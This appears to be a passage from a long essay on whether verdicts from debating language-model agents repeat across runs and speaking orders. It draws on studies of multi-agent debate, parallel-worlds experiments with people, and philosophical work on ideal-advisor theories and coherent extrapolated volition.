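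Taking a majority vote over repeated answers barely improves consistency when a model is almost evenly divided on a case. If the model clears Mara 55% of the time, two single answers match 50.5% of the time, and two majority votes, each over five answers, match 51.7% of the time. On clear cases, single answers already match most of the time, so voting has little to improve. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) put moral and subjective questions to four models six times each and found their answers generally consistent, with a few highly variable cases.

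Agreement also has to be calculated case by case. A model that clears the same 70 of 100 narrators in every run and blames the other 30 gives "not at fault" in 70% of cases, but its verdicts are perfectly repeatable.

### Debate as a martingale

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate between copies of a language model as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its belief in that answer. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each.

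Suppose three copies each start with a count of 7 for clearing Mara and 3 for blaming her, a belief of 70%. On average, 2.1 of their three answers will clear her, so the expected belief after one exchange is

(7 + 2.1)/(10 + 3) = 9.1/13 = 70%

In a particular debate, belief rises to 77% if all three answers clear her and falls to 54% if all three blame her. Choi and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, a jar of coloured balls in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect on the mixture, but the expected mixture never changes.

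The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. Copies arranged in a line, where those at the ends read only the middle one, may not meet it, because they see different answers and form different beliefs. If different models all read one another, an individual model's belief can drift, but the group's combined belief is still a martingale if all the models have the same total count.

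Choi and colleagues use the theorem to explain why debate alone doesn't improve accuracy. It also limits agreement between runs. Let S be the share of agents who clear Mara, and suppose that S is a martingale and that every discussion ends in unanimity. S then finishes at either 1 or 0, so its expected final value is simply the probability that the group clears her. Since the expected value never changes, and a solo answer clears her with probability p,

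P(group clears Mara) = E[S at the end] = E[S at the start] = p

Two discussions therefore match with probability p² + (1 − p)², as often as two solo answers do. Adding agents or rounds does not change this probability. The same argument works for more than two verdicts, because it applies to each verdict separately.

In Choi's model, agents don't have to become unanimous, and a group that votes after a short debate keeps some of the benefit of voting. With starting counts of 7 and 3, two groups of three agents reach the same answer 66.1% of the time if they vote straight away, and 65.7% if they exchange answers once, answer again and then vote. With starting counts of 0.7 and 0.3, which make agents respond much more strongly to one another, the rate after debate falls to 62%.

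### Whether real debates behave this way

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks. Single agents averaged 72.1% accuracy for Qwen and 62.0% for Llama. A majority vote before any debate was right 76.9% and 72.4% of the time, but after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses, the vote was right 70.5% and 67.6% of the time. Debate erased all of Qwen's gain from voting and almost half of Llama's, as one would expect if agents converge without moving towards the truth. Much of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99% to 67%.

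The average accuracy of the individual agents changed little from round to round on most benchmarks, although Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. Choi and colleagues tested this more directly by running the next round of formal logic debates five times from the same point. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

But these averages can hide drift on individual questions. Suppose agents give the right answer 70% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. If debate always leads a group to its members' most common answer, average accuracy stays at 50%, while agreement between runs rises from 58% to 100%. So an unchanged average is weak evidence that debate doesn't affect repeatability.

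Later work describes debates in which beliefs do drift. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5 3B behaved much as the martingale model predicts, while the accuracy of Qwen3 4B rose over the rounds. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the right answer if agents take account of one another's confidence and that confidence correlates with being right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same effect by having each agent privately critique the debate, provided the critique tends to favour the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale model with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a response that strongly fits the right answer.

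All of these accounts concern drift towards a known answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested for drift on value-laden questions, using posts from the Reddit forum "Change My View". Two copies of a model argued opposite sides, and another model gave the belief expressed at each step a score from 0 to 1. The researchers then measured how well the belief before a step predicted the change during it. If the beliefs followed a martingale, the earlier belief wouldn't predict the change at all.

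In the debates, belief moved further in the direction it already leaned in 17 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, though the effect was statistically significant in only four. When a single model reasoned step by step without a partner, all 18 effects were positive and significant. A typical score for the debates was about 0.09, which means a 40-point gap between the beliefs on two questions would widen by almost 4 points in one step.

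Because this drift strengthens a model's early belief, it could make repeated runs more alike if the model leans the same way on a question every time, or less alike if its early belief varies from run to run. The analysis pools many questions, so it can't separate these possibilities. Doing so would require running each question repeatedly.

### Drift towards a leaning

Discussion can in principle make verdicts more repeatable, because groups can move towards a model's built-in leaning even when most members start on the other side. Suppose three copies answer separately and then adopt the majority's verdict, except that when they split two to one for blaming Mara, they clear her half the time. They clear her in 88% of runs overall, and two runs reach the same verdict 79% of the time. Two majority votes of three independent answers match less often, at 66%, while two votes of nine match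 slightly more often than the discussions do.

If discussion instead moves the copies away from the model's usual verdict, two groups agree less often than two solo answers do. For example, if the copies become more critical and groups clear Mara only half the time, two groups reach the same verdict 50% of the time.

A designer can also create drift with a few lines of prompt. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of a disease that compresses the spinal cord in the neck. The agent chairing the discussion made the decision, most often to operate now or to order more tests first. For each case, the case reports and risk assessments stayed word for word the same, and only the instructions to the chair and its deputy changed. Each version of the instructions was run three times per case.

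An autocratic chair was told to rule quickly and reject objections, an avoidant chair to magnify risks and shift responsibility to the family, and a consultative chair to ask junior colleagues for their opinions.

| Chair | Rulings to operate now | Cases in which all three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
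| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The last column shows how often three runs would agree if the chair ignored the case and drew each ruling at random, in the proportions it used overall. The autocratic and avoidant chairs were highly consistent across runs, but mainly because they gave nearly every patient the same answer. Two runs gave the same ruling 65% of the time without a persona, 90% with the autocratic chair and 93% with the avoidant one.

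In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans suggested both pressure on the spinal cord and excess fluid in the brain. Without a persona, the chair reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair was consistent, choosing neck surgery every time, but it never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later put in a shunt to drain the fluid.

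A moral panel could reach 100% agreement between runs by clearing every narrator without reading the posts. Comparing its agreement with the level expected by chance would expose this, but wouldn't show that the verdicts are wrong, because every narrator in the collection might deserve to be cleared. Bai and colleagues also didn't test how often a single agent would have agreed with itself, so their experiment shows how a chair can affect repeatability but doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

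### Committees whose runs move apart

Shimao and colleagues come closest to directly comparing discussion with separate judgments. Their five-agent committees discussed 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In each of the 20 rounds, every agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and up to 15 earlier arguments, then stated its argument and its preferences among the three options.

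To remove random variation, Shimao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B on their own hardware, always picked the highest-scoring token and fixed every other setting that could affect the calculation. Repeating a discussion then produced an identical transcript. They then gave the committees 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

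They measured how far the discussions moved apart by averaging the five agents' preferences in each run and comparing the averages. With R runs, and p̄ᵢ(t) for the average preference in run i after round t, the divergence is

D(t) = 2/(R(R − 1)) · Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖

where the sum covers every pair of runs and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If one committee divides its preference 50%, 30% and 20% and another 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance between them is 0.14. Shimao and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A positive slope λ means that the distance grows by a factor of e^λ per round.

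The slope was positive in almost every scenario, and harmless rewording often changed the final decision. Shimao and colleagues also calculated a fragility score, the share of versions that did not lead to the most common decision. At a fragility of 0.6, only 40% of versions lead to the most common decision. Two randomly chosen versions would lead to the same decision 34% to 36% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected if the committee picked one of the three options at random.

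A growing distance doesn't by itself show that discussion makes decisions less repeatable. In a martingale debate, average preferences also spread apart as each group approaches unanimity, yet two groups still match as often as two solo answers. A comparison without discussion is more informative. When the committee members judged each scenario once, separately, their decisions were often less fragile, especially in scenarios where discussion had made them most fragile, although this didn't hold in every setting. Rewording already affected the separate judgments, and discussion tended to amplify the effect.

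The martingale model offers a simple explanation for part of this. Five separate judgments benefit from voting, but agents who influence one another lose some of that benefit. The comparison doesn't show whether a committee was also less stable than one agent answering alone.

### Roles, mixed models and memory

Shimao and colleagues also ran committees through companies' ordinary online services, where they could not control how the models' responses were computed. They set the temperature to 0 and repeated each discussion about 20 times with identical wording. Some committees used only GPT-4.1 mini, and others combined five models from four companies. In some committees, the agents also had roles, with one as chair and the others speaking for welfare, rights, equity and security. The table gives the results for a health scenario. The last column is calculated from the slope.

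| Committee | Slope λ | Growth in distance from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Five models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Five models, roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

In the other scenarios too, the runs usually diverged least when the committee used a single model without roles. Mixing models may make a committee's verdicts harder to repeat, but no simple rule about diversity fits the results, because assigning roles made the single-model committee less stable and the mixed committee more stable. The slopes measure only how fast the runs separate, so a committee with a steep slope can still end with its runs close together if they started very close.

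The chair's role, which was to draw the discussion together, contributed most to the divergence in the health scenario. Shimao and colleagues removed this role in five scenarios, and the estimated slope fell in all of them, though the evidence was clearest in two. A chair that summarises the debate may pass an accidental emphasis on to all the other agents at once. By contrast, Bai's autocratic chair made runs more alike because it pushed every case in the same direction.

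Runs diverged less when agents had a shorter memory. When agents saw only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, the slope fell in all four scenarios tested, and showing them a single argument lowered it in both scenarios where Shimao and colleagues tried that. Runs seem to diverge partly because agents keep returning to what they have already said. The agents still received the whole scenario in every round, so they couldn't lose its facts as Wan's agents did, but they could lose a good point made earlier. Shortening memory to make runs more consistent may therefore make the discussion less useful.

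Shimao and colleagues show that making a program perfectly reproducible doesn't make its decisions robust, because a trivial change to the wording can still change the outcome. They do not claim that all committees are unstable. The discussions were about policy choices, not judgments of blame, and the fully controlled experiments used one small model.

### How one near-tie can change a decision

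In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the points where a discussion can split. At each step, they compared the scores of the two highest-scoring tokens to find near-ties, where a small disturbance could change a word that every later agent would read.

A reproducible committee of five Qwen2.5 7B agents chose between three systems of universal health coverage. At selected tokens, the researchers slightly changed the numbers in one of the model's last layers and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at near-ties, where the top choices were almost equally likely, and in none of 2,560 trials at tokens where the top choice was well ahead. Excluding the two largest sizes of change, the rate was 3.7% at near-ties and still zero at the other tokens.

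Disturbances designed to narrow the gap between the top two tokens changed the text 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for equally large ones designed to widen it. The contrast between near-ties and other tokens persisted in five more policy scenarios, with a smaller model, and when the researchers excluded punctuation.

Most changes of wording are harmless, so Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the altered discussions run to the end. The text that followed was different in all 15. The committee's preferences or decision changed in four of them, and the final decision changed in three. Sixteen control runs without a disturbance reproduced the original discussion exactly.

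The study shows a complete path from a near-tie between two tokens to a different group decision, with no randomness and no change in the case. Three out of 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers selected discussions whose text had already changed, and all 15 concerned the same scenario. The disturbances were also artificial and may not resemble the rounding differences that arise on a busy server. The study didn't include a single agent writing alone, whose answer can also change because of one word, so it doesn't show that discussion makes the problem worse.

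### Parallel worlds with people

Social scientists have studied the same question in people by repeating the same process in separate groups. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment in which 14,341 participants downloaded songs they had never heard before. Only some could see what earlier participants had chosen, and those who could were divided into separate "worlds", each with its own record of past choices. Stronger social influence made success both more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

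Macy, Deri and colleagues applied the design to political opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). They randomly divided 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans into ten worlds and asked whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and licensed jurors. In eight worlds, participants saw which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far. In the other two, they answered without this information.

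Seeing earlier opinions more than doubled the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the side each party took varied from world to world. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between any two worlds with social influence, the parties had swapped sides 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The positions of the first ten participants predicted those of everyone after them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.18 for the positions people took without influence. Anyone who saw only one of these worlds would probably have concluded that the parties held deep and opposing convictions on these issues.

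Early accidents don't always last. Macy and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which people had few settled opinions. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, reanalysed three parallel-worlds experiments to find out when a group gets stuck on the option that people find less appealing. They compare two quantities:

- d is how much more often people choose the more appealing option when both are equally popular.
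- M is the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it goes from just under half of earlier choices to just over half.

They prove that a long sequence of people can get stuck on the less appealing option whenever M is greater than d. In the experiments, this happened on 28 of the 29 questions that met the condition and rarely on the others. On seven questions, mostly matters of taste, no group got stuck, even when the researchers gave the less appealing option a false lead of about 110 choices to 10.

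Researchers could estimate the same quantities for a language model by showing it different tallies of earlier verdicts. If a model clears Mara 70% of the time when the tally is even, d is 40 percentage points. With a jump M of 50 points, the theory gives at least a 7% chance that a long sequence of agents would get stuck on blaming her, and at least a 37% chance if the model clears her only 52% of the time. The theory assumes that agents respond to the tally and ignore arguments, so these numbers would be only a starting point for a real panel.

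### The test that moral discussions still need

No published study appears to have run a parallel-worlds experiment on moral cases with language models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each forum debate once, and researchers who repeated moral discussions averaged the results instead of comparing them with one another.

Such an experiment would put each moral case to many separate panels with the same agents, wording and protocol. It would also need a control condition in which the same model gives as many answers without any discussion, followed by a vote. If the panels' verdicts matched one another more often than the results of repeated votes did, discussion would have made the outcome more repeatable than voting alone.

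Researchers should change the speaking order in some panels so they can tell order effects from sampling noise. Repeating the experiment with rewordings that keep the same meaning would test for the fragility that Shimao and colleagues found, which repetition with identical wording can miss.

Running 100 cases 20 times in each of the six possible speaking orders of three agents would take 12,000 discussions. This is feasible, since Sachdeva and van Nuenen's main experiments used 15,000. The cases should include some on which the model is evenly divided, because a panel tested only on easy cases would look stable whatever its protocol. They should also include some on which the model is nearly always consistent, because a panel tested only on divided cases might look more arbitrary than it would be in ordinary use.

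## Whether an order-dependent discussion can have moral authority

If a panel blames Mara in one speaking order and clears her in another, it is unclear whether either verdict should carry moral authority. Philosophers have long faced a similar problem. Some theories hold that the right values are those people would have after ideal reflection or discussion, but where that process ends might also depend on what came first.

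### Values people would hold after ideal reflection

According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would advise. The theories are based on advice because the person and the advisor have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed version already knows and has no wish to look. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) traces the underlying idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and describes Peter Railton's 1986 version.

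*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The last condition makes discussion part of the proposal, since Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to model people who make all their decisions alone. The AI would act only where these wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone might prefer not to be turned into paperclips (Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*).

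Discourse ethics, which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas helped develop, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion between real people where all may speak, nobody is under pressure, and only the better argument counts. But an equal right to speak doesn't guarantee equal influence. Rafiee Rad and colleagues' model of anchoring contains no arguments, but they expect that adding arguments would not remove the anchoring effect, because the reasons people hear first might carry more weight.

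### When experience changes the judge

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarise it, that an ideal advisor can judge some lives only by living them, but that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who lives in luxury before entering a monastery may find the monastery bleak, while someone who starts in the monastery may find luxury empty, so neither order gives a neutral comparison.

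Sobel therefore considers an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. The forgetting works much like a synchronous first round, but the advisor still has to combine the results. Remembering a life alongside many others may be so unlike living it that the final judgment is unreliable. An advisor's views may also change over time, so that many informed versions of one person give conflicting advice.

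Connie Rosati (1995) doubts that one advisor could appreciate very different lives at all. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Each life requires a different sort of person to appreciate it fully, and an advisor who could become both might have no stable personality from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. The objection is also weaker if the advisor needs to know only what the actual person could know.

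In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questions whether living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He suggests judging possible experiences by a person's current values. This would stop later experiences from overriding those values, but current values also depend on the order in which the person happened to encounter people and ideas.

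### The argument from arbitrariness

The case against order-dependent verdicts can be stated as an argument:

1. A discussion's verdict has moral authority only if it rests on features relevant to the question.
2. Speaking order is not relevant to the question.
3. A different speaking order would have produced a different verdict.
4. The verdict therefore has no moral authority.

The requirement of relevance is too strict as it stands. A hospital with one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally may reasonably toss a coin. The coin has nothing to do with medicine, but it gives both patients an equal chance, and both outcomes are acceptable. Drawing the speaking order at random also gives every participant an equal chance to go first. That is fairer to the participants but not fair to Mara, who could reasonably object to being blamed because of a random draw.

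Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests a condition that helps explain the difference. The actual person must in principle be able to reasonably accept an ideal advisor's advice, which requires that someone the person has good reason to trust could see why it is justified. The hospital can justify its coin toss to the patient who loses. The panel can give Mara its arguments, but if a different speaking order would have led it to equally persuasive arguments for the opposite verdict, those arguments don't explain why she should accept this one.

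A verdict can also have authority as evidence, even if the method behind it is sometimes wrong. Suppose that each question has a right answer and that reversing two speakers changes a yes-or-no verdict in 20% of cases. In each of those cases one order gives the wrong answer, so a panel that picks its order by coin toss is wrong in at least 10% of all cases. It could still be right in the other 90%. *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, similarly notes that much of the argument fails if the ideal judge can make mistakes.

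That defence applies only if the discussion is meant to discover something. Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish ideal-advisor theories, which usually define what is good for a person, from coherent extrapolated volition, which is a method for discovering it. An imperfect method can still be useful. But if a definition makes Mara both at fault and not at fault, depending on who spoke first, it defines nothing unless it also specifies the speaking order.

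A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who uses a watch to show why the distinction matters. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right, and charged batteries wouldn't make it more accurate. In the same way, someone who thinks ideal discussion creates moral truth can't reject a speaking order for leading to the wrong answer. They need some other reason to prefer one order, such as fairness.

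Speaking order is usually irrelevant to whether Mara did anything wrong, but it can affect how well a group judges her. A group may need to hear what she promised before it can understand an argument about breaking the promise. A court might let the accused speak last so that they can answer every charge. A panel that chooses an order for reasons like these isn't arbitrary merely because another order would produce a different verdict. But when the agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, there is no such reason to let copy A speak before copy B.

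Researchers have to establish for each case whether a different speaking order would have changed the verdict, since a single reversal could also come from random sampling. A verdict that changes because of sampling is still arbitrary, but order isn't the cause. If a case gets the same verdict in every order, the argument from order dependence doesn't apply to it.

When speaking order is irrelevant to a moral question but determines which of several incompatible verdicts a discussion reaches, the discussion gives no reason to prefer that verdict to the one a different order would have produced. The discussion may still have ruled out other options or raised useful considerations.

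### When several outcomes are acceptable

One reply is that a discussion can have more than one acceptable outcome. Suppose the panel is asked how Mara should make amends and recommends an apology in some speaking orders and a new lock in others. Either might be enough. If so, the discussion has narrowed the options, and speaking order only determines which one is chosen, much as the hospital's coin does.

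This is harder to say about blame, because "at fault" and "not at fault" can't both be true in the same sense. One could instead call the case borderline. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* defends this kind of answer about the value of lives, arguing that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, the two lives may be incomparable. The commenter notes that a good definition of baldness doesn't draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair.

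The fact that a panel reached both verdicts doesn't show that both are acceptable. A panel of careless agents would reach many verdicts, and by the same reasoning, all of them would be acceptable. We need a separate reason to think the case is borderline, such as good arguments on both sides that remain convincing after everyone has heard them.

Even an acceptable outcome may not bind someone who could reasonably have reached a different one. Shemmer imagines that a fully informed version of a person converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require. The informed version then wants the actual person to convert too, although this would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. An order-dependent discussion may likewise show that a view is reasonable without showing that everyone must adopt it.

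### Keeping only what survives every order

A stricter approach is to run the discussion in every speaking order and keep only verdicts that never change. This removes any advantage from a particular order, but it can require too many discussions to be practical. Three agents have six possible orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Random variation in the models' outputs can also make a verdict look order-dependent when it isn't. Each order therefore needs several runs, because a panel that clears Mara 95% of the time in any order will clear her in all of six runs only 74% of the time.

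A verdict reached in every speaking order may still be wrong. All six discussions may make the same mistake, and the verdict might still change if someone reworded the case without changing its substance, as happened with the policy committees that Shimao and colleagues studied.

The rule also leaves some cases without a verdict, so somebody has to choose a default. If nobody may blame Mara without agreement in every speaking order, the default favours Mara. If her neighbour may demand compensation unless every order clears her, it favours the neighbour. Either default may be justified, but it isn't a result of the discussion.

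Yudkowsky's proposal deliberately requires more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to prevent a specific harm. He imagines an 80% probability that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This might be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to encourage everyone to fill their lives with it. This caution makes sense when a mistaken action would be hard to reverse, but it is less helpful when doing nothing also causes serious harm.

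### Combining the orders

Instead of requiring all orders to agree, a designer could combine their results. The combination then needs a rule, and reasonable rules can disagree.

Suppose A and B each rate Mara's blame at 70 out of 100, and C rates it at 7. A final rating above 50 means "at fault". The agents follow Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's simplest model, in which the first, second and third speakers' starting opinions have weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

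| Speaking order | Final rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 61 | At fault |
| B, A, C | 61 | At fault |
| A, C, B | 52 | At fault |
| B, C, A | 52 | At fault |
| C, A, B | 34 | Not at fault |
| C, B, A | 34 | Not at fault |

If each order gets one vote, Mara is at fault by four votes to two. If the designer averages the ratings, the result is 49, and she is not at fault. If all six orders must agree, the discussion produces no verdict.

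Counting votes treats a rating of 52 the same as one of 61, so it ignores how close some of the discussions were. Averaging takes this into account, but it assumes the numbers measure blame on a meaningful common scale. It also gives extreme opinions more influence. If C had rated Mara's blame at 20 instead of 7, the average would have been 53 and she would have been judged at fault, although C would still have thought her largely blameless.

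In this model, averaging over all six orders also makes the discussion pointless. Each agent speaks in each position equally often, so their opinions get equal weight and the result is exactly the average of their starting ratings. Counting the verdicts from the six orders gives the same result here as a vote before the discussion, which A and B would have won. After six discussions, the designer still has to choose between voting and averaging. Real agents can learn from one another's arguments, so their discussions might add something, but averaging still doesn't separate changes of opinion caused by good arguments from those caused by conformity.

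Yudkowsky argues that coherent extrapolated volition should not work by simple majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The result therefore depends on how the AI measures strength and clarity, just as the average in Mara's case depends on the rating scale.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider using a parliament to combine the conflicting views of one person's informed selves. An AI would simulate versions of the person that start from different times and develop along different paths. Some of them would then vote on decisions and trade support with one another. Path dependence is useful here because the parliament can include the results of many paths instead of relying on one. But someone has to choose the members, and if most paths drive the person insane, choosing at random could produce what Muehlhauser and crazy88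 call "a vote by the mad". A commenter also asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when it isn't accepted as a final answer to conflicts between people.

A commenter on the essay *CEV* points out another choice of order, which shuffling the speakers doesn't settle. An AI could extrapolate each person's wishes and then look for agreement, or combine people's present wishes and extrapolate the result. The commenter would combine first. The essay argues that people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes, so agreement becomes harder the further an AI extrapolates. But combining first may preserve a compromise that rests on mistakes people would have corrected.

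If the idealised group chooses its own rule and that choice also depends on speaking order, the group needs another rule to combine the choices made under different orders. Yudkowsky recognises a version of this problem. His proposal lets the initial process rewrite itself, but he acknowledges that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different final ones, each consistent by its own standards. An AI could compare the final definitions to see whether one clearly stands out, but if none does, somebody has to choose.

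### Treating disagreement as a warning

When different speaking orders lead to different conclusions, the disagreement may be most useful as a sign that the case needs more thought. Yudkowsky uses the word "spread" for when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and says the AI should then leave options open. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, an early version of the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. So order dependence could greatly reduce the number of questions on which the AI may act, but it doesn't refute his proposal.

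The equivalent for a hospital ethics panel would be to report that the verdict changed with the speaking order and pass the case to people, along with the arguments from both sides. This is more honest than presenting one transcript as the answer. Reporting this weakness also gives the hospital information that a single discussion would have hidden.

Different verdicts under different speaking orders may still reflect the agents more than the case. A very conformist model can change its verdict with the order on an easy question, while a model that rarely changes its answer can give the same verdict in every order on a hard one. Researchers could check whether the cases where the verdict depends on order also divide thoughtful people who have heard the same arguments. If they don't, a designer should treat the disagreement as a fault in the panel rather than as evidence of a moral dilemma.

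### Comparison with human deliberation

Human discussions also depend on speaking order, yet few people would conclude that every jury, parliament and ethics committee lacks authority. If a simulated panel is meant to help a hospital board, the fair comparison is with the board's usual decisions, which are also subject to arbitrary influences such as who speaks first. A somewhat arbitrary panel could still be an improvement.

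Human institutions don't get all their authority from the quality of their reasoning. Members of a hospital board may have legal responsibility for its decisions, and patients can question them or appeal. A panel of agents doesn't gain that authority by being as consistent as the board. Repeating a discussion is also much easier with agents than with people, who remember what they said last time, so a designer who could easily check other speaking orders has less excuse for relying on one.

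The comparison with people is less helpful for proposals that an AI should follow the conclusions of ideal deliberation. These proposals rely on idealised conclusions because people's actual opinions are often mistaken, so being no worse than an ordinary committee isn't enough. An AI that applied the result of one discussion everywhere would also repeat that discussion's accidental mistakes everywhere, while thousands of separate committees make different mistakes and can learn from one another.

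### What agreement among copies can show

Suppose the agents clear Mara in every run, whatever the speaking order. This removes the objection about order, but if all the agents are copies of one model, their agreement adds little evidence that the verdict is right.

Assume that the question has a right answer, that both answers are equally likely at the start, and that the model leans towards the right one in 70% of such cases. Each copy states the model's leaning 95% of the time. If one copy clears Mara, the probability that she is not at fault is 68%. If ten copies separately clear her, it rises to 70%, and more copies cannot raise it above that. If ten judges who were each right 68% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, all cleared her, the probability would be more than 99.9%.

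We can tell almost conclusively from the ten copies which way the model leans, but not whether the leaning is justified. We might also learn something from it about the people whose writing the model was trained on, but only a comparison with those people could establish this.

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many individual people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. Agreement among copies of one model is a poor substitute, because a thousand copies don't represent a thousand people, even if each has a different name.

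### Whether simulated participants can represent people

Giving agents different personas makes their arguments more varied, but it doesn't establish that they speak for anyone. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a programmer replaces a man called Fred with a potted plant, interprets its waving leaves, and calls the process an extrapolation of Fred's wishes, but calling it that doesn't make it one. Likewise, a persona labelled "disability rights advocate" represents disabled people only if it reliably reflects what they think and how they would respond to new arguments.

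Designers could test part of this by asking real people about a case, presenting them with several arguments, and checking whether the opinions of their simulated counterparts change in the same way. Matching people's initial opinions would not be enough, because a persona could start with the same opinion as the real person and then adopt the first speaker's view when that person would not. The test should also vary the order of the arguments, because people's conclusions may depend on order too. If they do, an accurate simulation would have to reproduce that dependence before anyone tried to remove it.

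Such tests work best for small changes. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation "short distance" if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and "long distance" if the person would find it incomprehensible. A designer can check a short-distance extrapolation by asking Fred, but not a long-distance one, because it is supposed to go far beyond what he now understands.

*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises the more basic question of what a model must capture about a person before it could grow wiser in the way that person might. In one of its thought experiments, a program that imitates someone on Twitter might reproduce their opinions and style but lack whatever would lead them to reconsider. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses Rosati's related worry that an account based on a person's current motives leaves out the kind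 of person they hope to become. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are among a person's motives. If so, a simulation has to include these ideals, which a record of the person's past opinions may not reveal.

Even an accurate simulation might not have authority over the person. Rosati argues that people may not care what their fully informed selves want. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it. Yudkowsky is similarly cautious about people who claim to act on a friend's deeper wishes. He thinks that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter between them.

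Habermas's discourse ethics also requires the people affected to take part in real discussions, instead of having someone else imagine the result. Simulated participants could help these people prepare by finding objections or showing how a different speaking order changes the outcome. But if Mara's neighbour has never agreed to let an agent speak for him, the agent's acceptance of her apology doesn't mean he has accepted it.
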